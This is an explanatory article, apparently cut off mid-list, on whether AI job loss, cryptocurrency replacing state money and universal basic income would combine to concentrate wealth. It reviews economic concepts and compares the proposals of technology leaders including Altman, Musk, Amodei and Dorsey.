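# Cryptocurrency, basic income and AI job loss: what technology leaders propose and whether it would concentrate wealth

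## What is the claim, and which terms does it rest on?

Artificial intelligence (AI), cryptocurrency and universal basic income (UBI) have separate histories, but a forecast that circulates in the technology industry combines them. In this forecast, AI and robots take over most paid work, cryptocurrency replaces state money, and citizens live on a regular payment that goes to everyone. This raises the question of who would own the machines, the currency and whatever funds the payment if wages no longer supported most households. The owners could be many people or very few.

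Written out, it contains three statements:

1. AI replaces labour: machines do most of the work for which employers now pay people.
2. Cryptocurrency replaces state money: people set prices, pay and save in digital assets that no government issues.
3. Citizens live on a universal payment: a regular sum, the same for everyone, covers the living costs that wages cover today.

Technology leaders disagree even about the payment itself, as Knight (2026) reported in *Basic Income is proposed by several AI leaders* for the Basic Income Earth Network (BIEN), an educational charity. An entrepreneur proposed pairing a basic income with AI and crypto to relieve people of drudgery as early as 2021, in *Modern Monetary Theory and a Basic Income for All*, an opinion article on the cryptocurrency news site CoinDesk.

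Each statement can be true while the other two are false. Alaska has paid all its residents an annual dividend from oil since 1982, according to *Radical Proposal*, an article from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI). Alaska pays in dollars, most adults there still work, and the sum is far too small to live on. Bitcoin could in principle displace the dollar in an economy with full employment, because its design doesn't depend on who does the work. AI could replace most labour in a country that keeps its currency and pays its citizens nothing.

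If the three statements were unrelated and each had a 50 per cent chance of being true, the whole forecast would have a 12.5 per cent chance. They are somewhat related, because mass unemployment would strengthen the political case for a universal payment, and a government or a company could choose to pay it in digital tokens. But the whole forecast can never be more probable than its least probable statement, so evidence for one statement does not carry over to the others.

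### Work and the labour share

Economists use the labour share to track how income is divided between workers and owners. *Labor share of output has declined since 1947* (2017), from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, calculates it as the compensation workers earn in a period divided by the value of what the economy produces in that period. The capital share is the part of income that goes to owners of assets as profit, interest or rent.

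Suppose a bakery adds $100 of value a day, after the cost of flour and electricity. The bakers get $60 and the owner gets $40, so the labour share is 60 per cent. If the owner buys a machine that does half of the bakers' work and lays half of them off, the remaining bakers get $30 of the same $100, and the labour share falls to 30 per cent. If instead the machine raises the value added to $200 and everyone keeps their job at the old wage, the bakers still get $60. The labour share also falls to 30 per cent, although no baker is poorer. The labour share can therefore fall by the same amount whether half the workers lose their jobs or none do.

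A whole country's income divides less neatly. *Capital Is Not Taking Half of America's Income*, an analysis by DiSalvo and York for the Tax Foundation, a US think tank, breaks down each dollar of gross domestic income in the second quarter of 2026. Employees received 50.4 cents, including 8.9 cents in benefits. Owners received nearly 17 cents in after-tax corporate profits, interest and rent. Another 6.7 cents went to people who run their own businesses or partnerships. Depreciation, the cost of replacing worn-out buildings, equipment and software, accounted for nearly 17 cents, and taxes on production and corporate profits accounted for 9.8 cents.

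Business owners' income is hard to classify because a typical proprietor both works in the business and has money invested in it (Mullin, 2019, *Three Measures of Labor's Share*). Excluding depreciation and taxes raises employees' share to 68.3 per cent and puts the capital share between 22.6 and 31.7 per cent, depending on how much of proprietors' income is counted as capital. The Bureau of Labor Statistics puts the labour share at 53 per cent for the same quarter. Its measure counts income before depreciation, includes an estimated wage for proprietors, and covers only the nonfarm business sector, about 75 per cent of the economy (Giandrea and Sprague, 2017, *Estimating the U.S. labor share*). Each measure is valid, but a comparison between two dates has to use the same one for both. The choice may matter more as AI spreads, because computer chips and software go out of date quickly and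 more of gross income then goes on replacing them.

Labour and capital are kinds of income, and one person can receive both. A nurse with a pension fund owns capital, and a chief executive's salary is labour income. How far a higher capital share widens the gap between households depends on which households own the capital.

### Money, tokens and stablecoins

*Anchoring trust in money* (2026), from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), lists money's three textbook roles as unit of account (the unit in which people state prices and debts), medium of exchange and store of value. The BIS is a bank for central banks, so its judgements on rivals to central-bank money may not be impartial.

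A digital file is easy to copy, so anyone who designs digital cash has to stop people from spending the same coin twice. Banks do it by keeping the accounts. Nakamoto, in *Bitcoin*, the 2008 paper that launched the first widely used cryptocurrency, proposed to do it without a bank:

- The payer signs a transaction with a secret digital key and broadcasts it to the computers in the network, which Nakamoto calls nodes.
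- Each node gathers new transactions into a block. It then searches for a number that gives the block a hash (a short code that a computer calculates from the block's contents) with enough zeros at the front. The search takes a great deal of computing, but anyone can check the answer in one step.
- The node that finds an answer broadcasts its block. The others accept it only if every transaction is valid and nobody has already spent the coins, and they show acceptance by building the next block on top of it.
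- The creator of the block collects new coins as a reward. This is how coins enter circulation, as there is no central issuer.

Every block includes the hash of the one before. To alter an old payment, an attacker would have to redo the computing for the block that contains it and for all later blocks, and then overtake the rest of the network. The scheme is safe as long as honest nodes have more computing power than any group of attackers.

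No government or company can create extra bitcoins by decree, but those who supply the computing have power over the rules, because nodes enforce them by accepting some blocks and rejecting others. On Ethereum, the BIS explains, participants instead gain the right to propose and check blocks by locking up some of their own tokens, while on BNB Chain and Tron a small group of validators does this work.

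A token is a unit of a cryptocurrency that a particular project issues. The holder of a bitcoin has no claim on anyone, and the bitcoin is worth what the next buyer will pay for it. The holder of a stablecoin has a claim on the issuer, which Sweden's central bank, the Riksbank, compares to a depositor's claim on a bank in *What are stablecoins?*. For example, a customer pays the issuer $100 and receives 100 tokens. The issuer puts the $100 into safe assets, and whoever holds the tokens later can return them for $100.

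The *GENIUS Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025), the American law on stablecoins, requires issuers to hold at least one dollar of reserves for every dollar of tokens. The permitted reserves are mainly cash, insured bank deposits, short-dated Treasury bills, loans against government securities, and funds that hold such assets (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The ECB, the euro area's central bank, published a working paper arguing that the word "coin" wrongly suggests something a person holds in the hand, when a stablecoin is an entry in a database of accounts. This matters in practice because issuers can freeze balances and, the BIS notes, have often done so.

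"Replacing state money" can therefore mean two things. If people priced bread and wages in bitcoin, the state would lose both the unit of account and the means of payment. If they paid with dollar stablecoins, a private company would run the payments but the dollar would remain the unit of account. According to the BIS, 99.4 per cent of stablecoins backed by ordinary currency, by market value, are pegged to the US dollar. Their spread suggests that people are adopting private payment systems, but is little evidence that they are giving up the dollar.

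One more tool belongs here, because any plan to pay people in new money runs into it. The equation of exchange is MV = PY, where M is the amount of money, V (velocity) is how many times a year people spend an average unit of it, P is the price level and Y is the quantity of goods and services sold. For an economy that sells only 500 loaves a year:

$1,000 × 5 = $10 × 500

If M doubles while V and Y stay the same, a loaf costs $20. If M doubles and people also spend each dollar half as often, a loaf still costs $10. *Why Does Velocity Matter?* (Thornton, 1983) points out that the equation is true by definition, so it predicts nothing until someone adds assumptions. The economist Irving Fisher assumed in 1911 that payment habits keep velocity fairly steady. In the American data Thornton examined, velocity growth varied a great deal from one quarter to the next. Anyone who uses the equation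 to forecast what a token will buy has to justify assumptions about velocity and output as well as the number of tokens.

### Basic income and other benefits

BIEN's *About basic income* defines basic income by five features. It is paid periodically rather than as a one-off grant, and in cash rather than as food, services or vouchers. It goes to individuals rather than households, and everyone receives it. It is also unconditional, with no means test and no requirement to work or be willing to work.

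Existing benefits fail one or more of these tests. Unemployment insurance pays people who have lost a job, usually for a limited time and only if they look for another. Means-tested aid goes to people with low income or few assets, and shrinks as they earn more. The Stanford Basic Income Lab's *What is Basic Income?* describes a guaranteed income as regular cash without conditions, but only for a selected group of residents.

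If a woman with no job receives $1,000 a month and then finds part-time work that pays $800 a month, how much of the benefit she keeps depends on the type of scheme. On unemployment insurance, she may lose some or all of it. Under a means-tested scheme that withdraws 50 cents for each dollar earned, she keeps $600 and has $1,400 in total. With a basic income, she keeps the full $1,000 and has $1,800 before tax. A millionaire gets $1,000 too, but may pay more than that in the taxes that fund it.

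BIEN's definition doesn't specify an amount or a source of funds, so payments of $50 and $5,000 a month both qualify. The forecast depends on a payment that people can live on, which is a much stronger condition than the existence of a basic income.

### Income, wealth and the Gini coefficient

Income is what a household receives over a period, and wealth is what it owns at a given moment, minus its debts. Suppose two households each earn $60,000 a year in wages and spend all of it. One also owns $100,000 of shares, which pay no dividend and rise in price by 7 per cent a year, while the other owns nothing. After ten years the shares are worth about $197,000, but the households' recorded incomes are still identical, because income statistics usually leave out gains on assets the owner has not sold.

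Suppose both households now lose their jobs. The one with shares can sell them and keep spending as before for a little over three years, while the other will struggle to cover its spending within weeks. A basic income of $20,000 a year for each household would make their incomes equal again but leave the $197,000 difference in wealth unchanged.

The usual summary of inequality is the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0, when everyone has the same, to 1, when one person has everything. The method in Our World in Data's *Measuring inequality* (2023) is to find the average gap between any two people and divide it by twice the mean. Let five people have incomes of $10,000, $20,000, $30,000, $40,000 and $100,000. The mean is $40,000. They form ten pairs, and the ten gaps add up to $400,000, an average of $40,000. The Gini coefficient is 40,000 ÷ 80,000, or 0.5. (Some formulas also pair each person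 with themselves, which gives 0.4 here. For a whole country the two versions almost coincide.)

Suppose a government now gives each of the five people $20,000 from oil revenue. The dollar gaps between their incomes stay the same, but the mean rises to $60,000, so the Gini coefficient for income falls to 0.33. If only the person whose income was $100,000 owned anything before the payment, the Gini coefficient for wealth was 1, and it stays at 1 unless the others save some of the money.

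The measure responds more to changes around the middle of the distribution than at the very top, so it can change only a little while the richest 1 per cent become much richer than everyone else. This is a weakness when assessing technology fortunes, and the shares of the top 1 per cent and top 10 per cent are a useful check.

### Who owns the asset, and who can change the rules

For every part of the forecast, it matters who owns the asset that gains value and who can change the rules. The table shows where to check both. It includes two alternatives to a basic income: a public wealth fund, which the state owns and which can pay its returns to citizens, and universal basic capital, which gives each person productive assets of their own.

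| Arrangement | Asset that could gain value | Who can change the rules |
|---|---|---|
| AI replaces labour | AI companies, data centres, chips, land | Company boards, lawmakers, regulators |
| Bitcoin as money | The coins | Those who run the network's computers |
| Stablecoins as money | The issuing company; the token stays at $1 | The issuer, lawmakers, regulators |
| Basic income | None for the recipient, unless they save | Lawmakers |
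| Public wealth fund | The fund's investments, which the state owns | Lawmakers, fund managers |
| Universal basic capital | Each citizen's own shares | Lawmakers, and shareholders by vote |

Trammell and Ho (2026) compare the last three arrangements similarly in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, an essay for the research group Epoch AI. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do any task a person can. With a basic income, citizens influence the capital only by voting for the politicians who tax and regulate companies. A state fund also votes as a shareholder, and it keeps collecting dividends if a company moves abroad. With universal basic capital, citizens cast the shareholder votes and collect the dividends themselves.

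Trammell and Ho acknowledge that the order is not strict. A democratic fund that votes its large holdings aggressively may steer companies better than millions of small shareholders, and people can buy shares with a basic income. A scheme's terms matter as much as its name. For example, if citizens may sell their shares the day they receive them, ownership could soon be as concentrated as before.

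## Which technology leaders say this, and what exactly do they propose?

Technology leaders who expect AI to disrupt work disagree about what people should receive as compensation. Their proposals include cash, company shares, computing capacity and lower taxes. Cash was the early favorite, and some leaders have changed their proposals in the past decade.

### Why cash appealed to Silicon Valley

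In *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962), the economist Milton Friedman proposed the best-known free-market version of cash welfare, a negative income tax under which the state would top up low incomes with money and drop most other welfare programmes. In their history of basic income, *Welfare for Markets* (2023), Anton Jäger and Daniel Zamora Vargas argue that cash later won support on the left as well as the right because both sides had lost confidence in public services and economic planning. If the state only sends money, recipients decide what they need and markets supply it.

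A city can help poor families with housing by building flats, which takes land, staff and years, or by sending each family $1,000 a month and letting them find a flat. The cash scheme is much easier to run and to copy elsewhere, but it does little good if there are no flats to rent.

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, gives much the same reason for liking cash. He dislikes how government has handled most anti-poverty policy, and TechSpot quoted him as saying that "if you could just give people money, they would make good decisions".

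Fear of automation was the other reason for interest in basic income. In January 2016 Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, announced that it would fund a study of basic income. Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook told Harvard's graduating class in 2017 that society should explore the idea. The entrepreneur Andrew Yang ran for the 2020 Democratic presidential nomination promising every American adult $1,000 a month, which he presented as a response to job losses from automation.

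### Sam Altman's move from cash to ownership

Altman's study paid 1,000 people on low incomes $1,000 a month from November 2020 to October 2023, and a comparison group of 2,000 people $50 a month. He raised $60 million for it, including $14 million of his own, according to Asia Business Daily. A few months after the payments began, he proposed a different plan for the whole country.

In *Moore's Law for Everything*, Altman (2021) predicted that AI would push the price of many kinds of labour towards zero and shift power from workers to owners. He therefore proposed taxing assets instead of wages. Each year, companies above a certain size would pay 2.5 per cent of their market value in shares, and landowners would pay 2.5 per cent of the value of their land in dollars. Both taxes would go into an American Equity Fund, which would pay dollars and shares to every citizen over 18 each year.

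His estimate of the payment starts from $50 trillion of company value and $30 trillion of land. He assumes that both double in ten years and that the tax itself knocks 15 per cent off their value. With 250 million adults:

($50 trillion + $30 trillion) × 2 × 0.85 × 2.5% ÷ 250 million = $13,600 a year

Altman gives the figure as about $13,500. If people received the taxes in the form companies and landowners paid them, about $8,500 would be shares and only $5,100 cash. The plan is thus part basic income and part universal basic capital. A company that issued new shares worth 2.5 per cent of its value every year would transfer about 22 per cent of its ownership to the public in a decade. Citizens could choose whether to keep those shares, because Altman would let them use what they had already received as they liked, though he would forbid them to sell or borrow against future payments.

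Altman proposed applying the full tax rates only once the economy had grown by 50 per cent, and limiting them by constitutional amendment so that voters could not keep raising their own payments. He worried that companies would return money to shareholders instead of investing it. He also warned that redistribution alone would fail if housing, healthcare and education kept getting more expensive.

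Altman's essay says that people will find new jobs, as they have after earlier technological revolutions, though many of the jobs will produce little economic value as people now measure it. At a seminar held by the research organisation GovAI, he summed up his policy as "Make everybody an owner". He also told the audience to take his technological predictions seriously but said his economic and policy ones were "probably bad", according to the transcript, GovAI's *Sam Altman and Bill Gale on Taxation Solutions for Advanced AI* (2022).

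Altman also co-founded Worldcoin, a cryptocurrency project that launched in 2023 and gives tokens to people who prove with an eye scan that they are human. Its founders presented it as a possible path to a basic income funded by AI. But a system for distributing payments doesn't have to replace the dollar, and none of Altman's proposals for the United States depends on replacing it.

In 2024 he suggested universal basic compute, in which "everybody gets a slice of GPT-7's compute" to use, resell or donate, for example to cancer research. GPT-7 stood for a future OpenAI model. He gave no further details, and the slice's value would depend on them. If the price of computing halves every two years, a fixed amount that sells for $1,000 today will sell for $250 in four years. A fixed percentage of all computing capacity could hold its value if total capacity grew as fast as the price fell.

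Altman went further in an interview published on 29 April 2026, The Most Interesting Thing in AI's *Sam Altman on Where AI Models Go Next, with Nicholas Thompson* (2026). He told Thompson, the chief executive of The Atlantic, that he no longer believed in universal basic income as much as he once had. Weeks, a newsletter writer, quotes him as now preferring "collective ownership that could be in compute or in equities or something else". He still thought a fixed cash payment could be useful. He had already called for wider ownership in 2021 and 2022, so the main change by 2026 was that he expected cash to achieve less.

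### OpenAI's industrial policy paper

OpenAI had published its own proposals three weeks before that interview, in a 13-page paper, *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*. Its central idea is a public wealth fund that would buy long-term assets in AI companies and other businesses that adopt AI, and could pay the returns directly to citizens. Gardels, in *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age*, quotes the company's aim of giving a stake to every citizen, including those with no money in financial markets. OpenAI left policymakers and AI companies to decide who would put in the first money.

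The Next Web's *OpenAI calls for robot taxes, a public wealth fund, and a four-day week* (2026) summarises the other main proposals:

- Governments would rely less on payroll taxes and more on taxes on capital gains and corporate income, and might tax automated labour.
- Employers would try out a 32-hour week, which OpenAI calls an "efficiency dividend" from AI. Pay would stay the same, Fortune (2026) reported, and firms would get incentives to keep and retrain their workers.
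- Unemployment payments and wage insurance would rise automatically when measures of AI job losses passed set thresholds, and fall again when conditions settled.

The tax proposal responds to a problem in how the United States raises money. Payroll taxes fund Social Security, the state pension system, so revenue falls if companies pay software suppliers instead of employees. Suppose workers get $60 of every $100 of income and pay 30 per cent in tax, while owners get $40 and pay 15 per cent. The government collects $24, but if the workers' share falls to $40 and the owners' rises to $60, it collects $21 while more people need help.

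OpenAI warned that the gains could concentrate in "a small number of firms like OpenAI", as quoted by The Decoder. But it did not commit itself to the remedies, and its page for the paper, *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), describes the ideas as "intentionally early and exploratory". More than 400 people and organisations responded, and in August the company awarded 14 grants totalling $1 million, plus up to $1 million in credits for its models. According to OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026), one grant will fund a comparison of employee ownership, social wealth funds and other ways to spread ownership, and another will fund a study of taxation as income moves from labour to capital. Results from both are due in 2027.

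In June, Fortune (2026) reported that AI companies might donate shares to start the fund. Industry estimates ranged from 1 to 5 per cent of each company. The government would probably need permission from Congress to hold the shares. On 2 July, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake* (Moon, 2026) relayed a Financial Times report that Altman was suggesting 5 per cent from each leading company.

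This is much less than he proposed in 2021, when the annual tax would have taken nearly 5 per cent in its first two years at the full rate and then continued. For a company worth $1 trillion, a single 5 per cent gift would be $50 billion, or $200 for each of 250 million adults. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a compulsory one-time transfer of 50 per cent of the stock of large AI companies, along with voting rights and seats on their boards. *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI*, a podcast from the Council on Foreign Relations, points out that the government could keep a 5 per cent stake itself or put the shares into investment accounts for children. Individual Americans would own shares only under the second option.

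### Elon Musk: high income, then no money

Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, expects AI and robots to make work optional. In a post on 17 April 2026, he called for "Universal HIGH INCOME via checks issued by the Federal government" as the best response to unemployment caused by AI. He added that there would be no inflation, because AI and robotics would make the output of goods and services grow far more than the money supply. The post, reproduced in Reason's *Elon Musk's Mistaken Call for a 'Universal High Income'* (2026), doesn't give an amount or name a tax. His reference to the money supply suggests he expects newly created money to pay for at least some of the checks.

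The equation of exchange implies that his promise of no inflation holds only if output grows at least as fast as the money supply, assuming people spend each dollar as often as before. If the government doubles the amount of money and machines triple output, prices fall by a third. If output grows by only half, prices rise by a third. The promise therefore depends on a forecast of output, and the government could well send the cheques before robots have raised output enough. Even if prices are stable on average, goods that robots can't multiply, such as land in a popular city, could become more expensive.

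Two months later Musk went beyond cheques and told the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis that money "will stop being relevant at some point in the future" (Rogelberg, 2026, *Despite his new trillionaire status, Elon Musk says money 'will stop being relevant'*). He reasoned that machines would run out of things to do for people, so output would outgrow the supply of money and prices would fall. Falling prices make each dollar buy more, but people would still need money as long as anything they want is scarce.

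The remarks that link Musk to cryptocurrency are about energy. In late 2025, on a podcast with the Indian investor Nikhil Kamath, he called energy "the true currency" and said that Bitcoin is based on it, because governments can't create energy by passing a law. The computers that add blocks to Bitcoin's ledger use a great deal of electricity, but owning a bitcoin gives no right to any of it. In the same conversation, Musk predicted that money would fade as a concept once AI and robots could meet everyone's needs. His prediction is more that money will decline than that cryptocurrency will replace it. In the meantime, the cheques he proposes would come from the federal government in dollars.

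Musk proposes a universal high income but has no matching plan for ownership. SpaceX's stock market flotation in June 2026 took his fortune above $1.1 trillion. When Diamandis asked about it, Musk replied that the figure only represented his percentage stakes in companies that do useful things. A universal high income could raise everyone's spending without changing those stakes.

### Dario Amodei and Anthropic's three levels of unemployment

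Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, predicted in January 2026 that AI would eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years, Fortune (2026) reported. The investor Vinod Khosla goes further and argues that AI could automate 80 per cent of current jobs by 2030, according to Fortune (2026).

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay, Amodei calls lasting job displacement "undesirable and dangerous" and says society should do everything it can to prevent or minimise it. He wants better data on job losses first, then incentives for employers to keep people. If AI still reduces the demand for labour permanently and on a large scale, he thinks many people will need long-term income support. The options he names include universal basic income, paid for by taxes on "relevant companies" or a higher capital gains tax, and universal capital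 accounts, which hold investments for each person.

Anthropic (2026) published a fuller plan at the same time, its *Economic Policy Framework*. It ties policies to the US unemployment rate.

**At about 5 per cent**, the first priority is to give people investment accounts before many lose their jobs, since investments need time to grow. The federal government already opens such accounts for children. Anthropic would extend them to young workers and people in the most exposed occupations, and eventually to all working-age adults. The accounts can currently hold only index funds, which track the whole market. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a summary that shares its title with Amodei's essay, proposes letting them hold stakes in AI companies.

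Anthropic would add training grants, tax credits for firms that move workers into new roles, and wage insurance. With wage insurance, someone who loses a $60,000 job and takes one at $40,000 might receive half the difference, $10,000 a year, for a limited time. American evidence suggests that it gets more people back into work, but the Canadian and German studies that Anthropic cites are less encouraging.

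**About 10 per cent.** Unemployment insurance would automatically last longer in every state. Displaced workers who had used up their benefits, and new entrants who had searched for work without success, could receive monthly payments for basic needs. These payments would have conditions, so they are not a basic income. At this level Anthropic would also support government rules to slow displacement, provided they applied to every firm, because a firm that slowed down alone would lose business to the others.

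**Above historical peaks.** The highest monthly unemployment rate in the modern US series is 14.8 per cent, in April 2020, and estimates for 1933 are around 25 per cent. If unemployment rose above these levels, Anthropic suggests moving benefits towards a common floor instead of basing them on people's old wages. It lists basic income, sovereign wealth funds and employee shares as ways to distribute money, and its options for raising money include higher capital gains taxes, consumption taxes and levies on AI use. But the company writes that it is "not yet ready to advocate specific policies" for this scenario, the only one that resembles the forecast of a world without wages.

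The unemployment rate is an imperfect trigger, as Anthropic acknowledges. It leaves out people who have stopped looking for work, and it doesn't change when people keep their jobs at lower pay. The company would also watch wages, participation in the labour force and labour's share of income. Some measures could become harmful as conditions worsen. A tax credit for keeping staff helps in a temporary shock, but in a permanent one it ties income more tightly to jobs that are disappearing.

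Neither Amodei's proposals nor Anthropic's involve a new currency.

### Jack Dorsey, Jeff Bezos and Larry Ellison

Jack Dorsey, the co-founder of Twitter and head of the payments company Block, comes closest to holding all three views. He told The Times in 2018 that the world would eventually have a single currency and that he believed it would be Bitcoin, probably within about ten years. In 2020 he gave $18 million to Mayors for a Guaranteed Income, a network of American mayors who run pilot programs that give residents cash. That year he also warned that AI would make many entry-level programming jobs less relevant.

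In February 2026 Block announced that it would cut its staff from more than 10,000 to just under 6,000, and Dorsey attributed the decision to what smaller teams could now do with AI tools. Block had also hired heavily during the pandemic, so the cuts are weak evidence of how many jobs AI alone removed. Dorsey's guaranteed income pilots paid selected residents in dollars, from donated money. He has not explained how a government could pay a universal income if the world ran on Bitcoin.

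Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, argued in the spring of 2026 that the bottom half of earners should pay no federal income tax, and that doubling his own taxes would not help a teacher in Queens, according to Axios' *AI billionaires brace for pitchforks*. The tax cut would help that teacher while she has a job. If AI took the job, she would have no wages to tax, so the exemption would not replace her lost pay.

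Larry Ellison, co-founder of the software company Oracle, is relevant to this debate mainly because he builds AI infrastructure. At the World Governments Summit in February 2025, he urged countries to bring their national data together so that AI models could use it. His proposal would change how states provide services, but it does not include a universal payment or a replacement for state money.

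### Technology leaders who reject basic income

Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, rejects both the forecast of mass job loss and the proposal for a basic income. In *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), he argues that people who fear mass unemployment assume there is a fixed amount of work to do. He says machines raise productivity, which lowers prices, and people then spend the money they save on other things, which creates new jobs. In his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, from the same year, he also objects on moral grounds. He writes that a basic income would turn people into "zoo animals to be farmed by the state", when they ought to be useful and productive.

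The two objections are independent, so Andreessen could be wrong about jobs and still be right that people need to feel useful. Amodei partly agrees with him about that need, since he considers meaning and purpose ultimately more important than income, but he concludes that people who lose their work to AI will need both income and purpose.

David Sacks, an investor who was then the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, dismissed basic income in June 2025 as a left-wing fantasy of putting everyone on welfare. Two months later he called predictions of mass job loss overhyped, because AI models still needed people to give them instructions and check their work. That argument becomes weaker as models need less supervision.

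Both men nevertheless support cryptocurrency. Andreessen's firm is one of its largest investors, and Sacks promoted it in government.

### Who expects cryptocurrency to take over?

In March 2023 Balaji Srinivasan, a former chief technology officer of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, bet $1 million that the price of bitcoin would rise from about $26,000 to $1 million within 90 days. He expected the dollar to collapse in hyperinflation. He conceded early, in May, with the price still below $30,000. Part of the money he paid out went to GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to poor people. The dollar did not collapse as he predicted, though losing a 90-day bet doesn't refute a long-term forecast.

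Others expect AI programs to adopt cryptocurrency more than people do. Brian Armstrong, the chief executive of Coinbase, argued in 2024 that AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) can't open bank accounts but can hold cryptocurrency wallets. His example was an agent that paid with USDC, a stablecoin pegged to the dollar. Even if agents did all their business this way, prices would still be in dollars. Coinbase earns income from USDC, so Armstrong has a commercial interest in agents using it.

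### How many hold all three views?

The table sets out each person's position. A dash means that the proposals and statements described above do not cover the point.

| Person | View on jobs | View on money | Proposed payment | Proposed funding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman | Much current work goes; new jobs appear | Co-founded Worldcoin; US plans use dollars | Shares, fund returns or computing capacity | Taxes on companies and land (2021); company shares (2026) |
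| Musk | Work becomes optional | Money loses relevance; energy is the "true currency" | Universal high income | No tax named |
| Amodei | Half of entry-level white-collar jobs at risk | – | Basic income or capital accounts if job loss is large and lasting | Company or capital gains taxes |
| Dorsey | AI lets smaller teams do more | Bitcoin becomes the single currency | Guaranteed income pilots | Donations so far |
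| Bezos | – | – | No income tax for the bottom half | – |
| Ellison | – | – | – | – |
| Andreessen | New jobs replace old ones | Invests in cryptocurrency | Rejects basic income | – |
| Sacks | Fears of mass job loss are overhyped | Supports cryptocurrency | Rejects basic income | – |
| Srinivasan | – | Bitcoin replaces the dollar | – | – |
| Armstrong | – | AI agents pay in cryptocurrency | – | – |

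None of the ten leaders clearly holds all three parts of the claim, which concern AI job loss, cryptocurrency and basic income. Musk holds the first and third, but expects money to lose its importance. Dorsey holds the second and has sympathy for the third, but he predicts that AI will shrink companies like his own, which is a much weaker claim than that it will replace most paid work. Altman has been involved with all three subjects, but he expects new jobs to appear, makes his proposals in dollars and now prefers giving people ownership to giving them cash.

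## Could cryptocurrency replace state money?

Dorsey and Srinivasan expect Bitcoin to replace state currencies, while Armstrong expects AI agents to pay in dollar stablecoins. A new currency can replace the dollar or the euro only if people pay with it, set prices in it and save in it. Bitcoin competes with state currencies for all three uses, but a dollar stablecoin competes only for paying and saving.

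### Paying, pricing and saving in bitcoin

Bitcoin's network adds a block of a few thousand transactions about every ten minutes, so it can process roughly seven payments a second. Visa processed about 234 billion payments in its 2024 financial year, an average of more than 7,000 a second. The Lightning Network, a system built on top of Bitcoin, gets round this limit by letting two people lock coins into a shared channel, pay each other as often as they like, and record only the opening and final balances on the main ledger. But opening a channel takes a transaction on the main ledger, and at seven a second it would take about 36 years to open one for each of the world's 8 billion people. Most people would have to leave their coins with a company that runs channels for them, much like a bank.

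Few people pay with cryptocurrency. In the US Federal Reserve's household survey for 2023, 7 per cent of adults had held or used it during the year, but only about 1 per cent had used it to buy something or make a payment.

Bitcoin's price swings are the main obstacle to setting prices in it. On 3 December 2026, the price fell 13.6 per cent in 24 hours to about $51,700, as Ivanov reported in *Bitcoin falls 13% to a 27-month low; $1.8B in bets liquidated* (2026). Two days later, according to EconoTimes' *Bitcoin Falls to $40,906.74, On Course for Worst Week* (2026), it fell as low as $40,906.74, about two-thirds below its October 2025 record of roughly $126,000. Someone who put $3,000 of rent money into bitcoin on the morning of 2 December had about $2,050 left at that low.

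EconoTimes' *BTC's 30-Day Volatility Exceeds 80% During a Drop to $50,900* (2026) reports that bitcoin's 30-day volatility, a measure of how widely daily price changes scatter, was above 80 per cent on 4 December. Volatility is usually given as an annual rate, and on that scale 80 per cent means a typical daily move of a little over 4 per cent. By comparison, many central banks aim for consumer prices to rise by 2 per cent a year. A café that paid for milk, rent and staff in dollars but priced its coffee in bitcoin would have to change its menu every morning.

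Supporters reply that bitcoin's price would become more stable if enough people used it for everyday spending. It might become somewhat more stable, but a central bank can issue or withdraw money when demand changes. Nobody can do that with bitcoin, so every change in demand affects its price.

Bitcoin has a better record as a long-term investment. A coin bought for about $1,000 at the start of 2017 was still worth 40 times as much at the December low. But savers can't know what their coins will buy in the month they need them. The BIS's *The next-generation monetary and financial system* (2025) classes Bitcoin and similar coins as speculative assets for this reason.

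Bitcoin could still circulate beside the dollar. Schilling and Uhlig (2018), in *Some Simple Bitcoin Economics*, modelled an economy in which every seller accepts both and people spend all their money each period. Suppose 100 loaves sell for $10 each, and buyers hold $800 in dollars and 20 bitcoins worth $10 each:

$800 + (20 × $10) = 100 × $10

If the price of bitcoin doubles, the coins are worth $400, and the central bank has to withdraw $200 from circulation to keep bread at $10. It can still control dollar prices, but only by reacting to the bitcoin market. The model assumes that Bitcoin has no technical problems, so it shows only that two currencies could coexist.

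### El Salvador's Bitcoin law

El Salvador ran the main national trial. The country had used the US dollar since 2001, and in September 2021 it made bitcoin legal tender as well. Businesses had to accept bitcoin unless they lacked the technology, and people could pay their taxes with it. The government offered $30 of free bitcoin to every citizen who signed up for its payment app, Chivo, and put $150 million into a fund so that merchants could immediately convert bitcoin into dollars. The law still kept the dollar as the reference currency for accounts.

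The economists Fernando Alvarez, David Argente and Diana Van Patten surveyed 1,800 Salvadoran households in person in early 2022 for *Are Cryptocurrencies Currencies?*. More than 60 per cent of people who had downloaded Chivo made no transactions after spending the bonus. About a fifth of firms accepted bitcoin, and it accounted for around 5 per cent of sales. Of the firms that sold anything for bitcoin, 88 per cent converted the proceeds into dollars.

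El Salvador's government made accepting bitcoin voluntary for businesses in January 2025, after agreeing a $1.4 billion loan with the International Monetary Fund. It also stopped taking taxes in bitcoin, but kept the coins it had bought.

Free coins, free conversion and a legal duty to accept bitcoin were not enough to get most Salvadorans to use it. The trial is weaker evidence about countries with collapsing currencies, because El Salvador already had a fairly stable one. But people who want to escape a collapsing currency can also choose dollars, as cash or stablecoins.

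### Falling prices under a fixed money supply

Bitcoin's rules cap the supply at 21 million coins, and the network has already issued more than 95 per cent of them. Suppose that an economy runs entirely on such a currency, that people spend each coin as often as before, and that AI makes output grow by 10 per cent a year. The equation of exchange then gives the price level:

P = MV ÷ Y, so each year prices change by a factor of 1 ÷ 1.10 = 0.909

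Prices fall by about 9 per cent a year, and after ten years they are 61 per cent lower. This affects people differently:

- A debtor who borrows 10 coins without interest for ten years pays back 10 coins that buy 2.6 times as much as the ones she borrowed.
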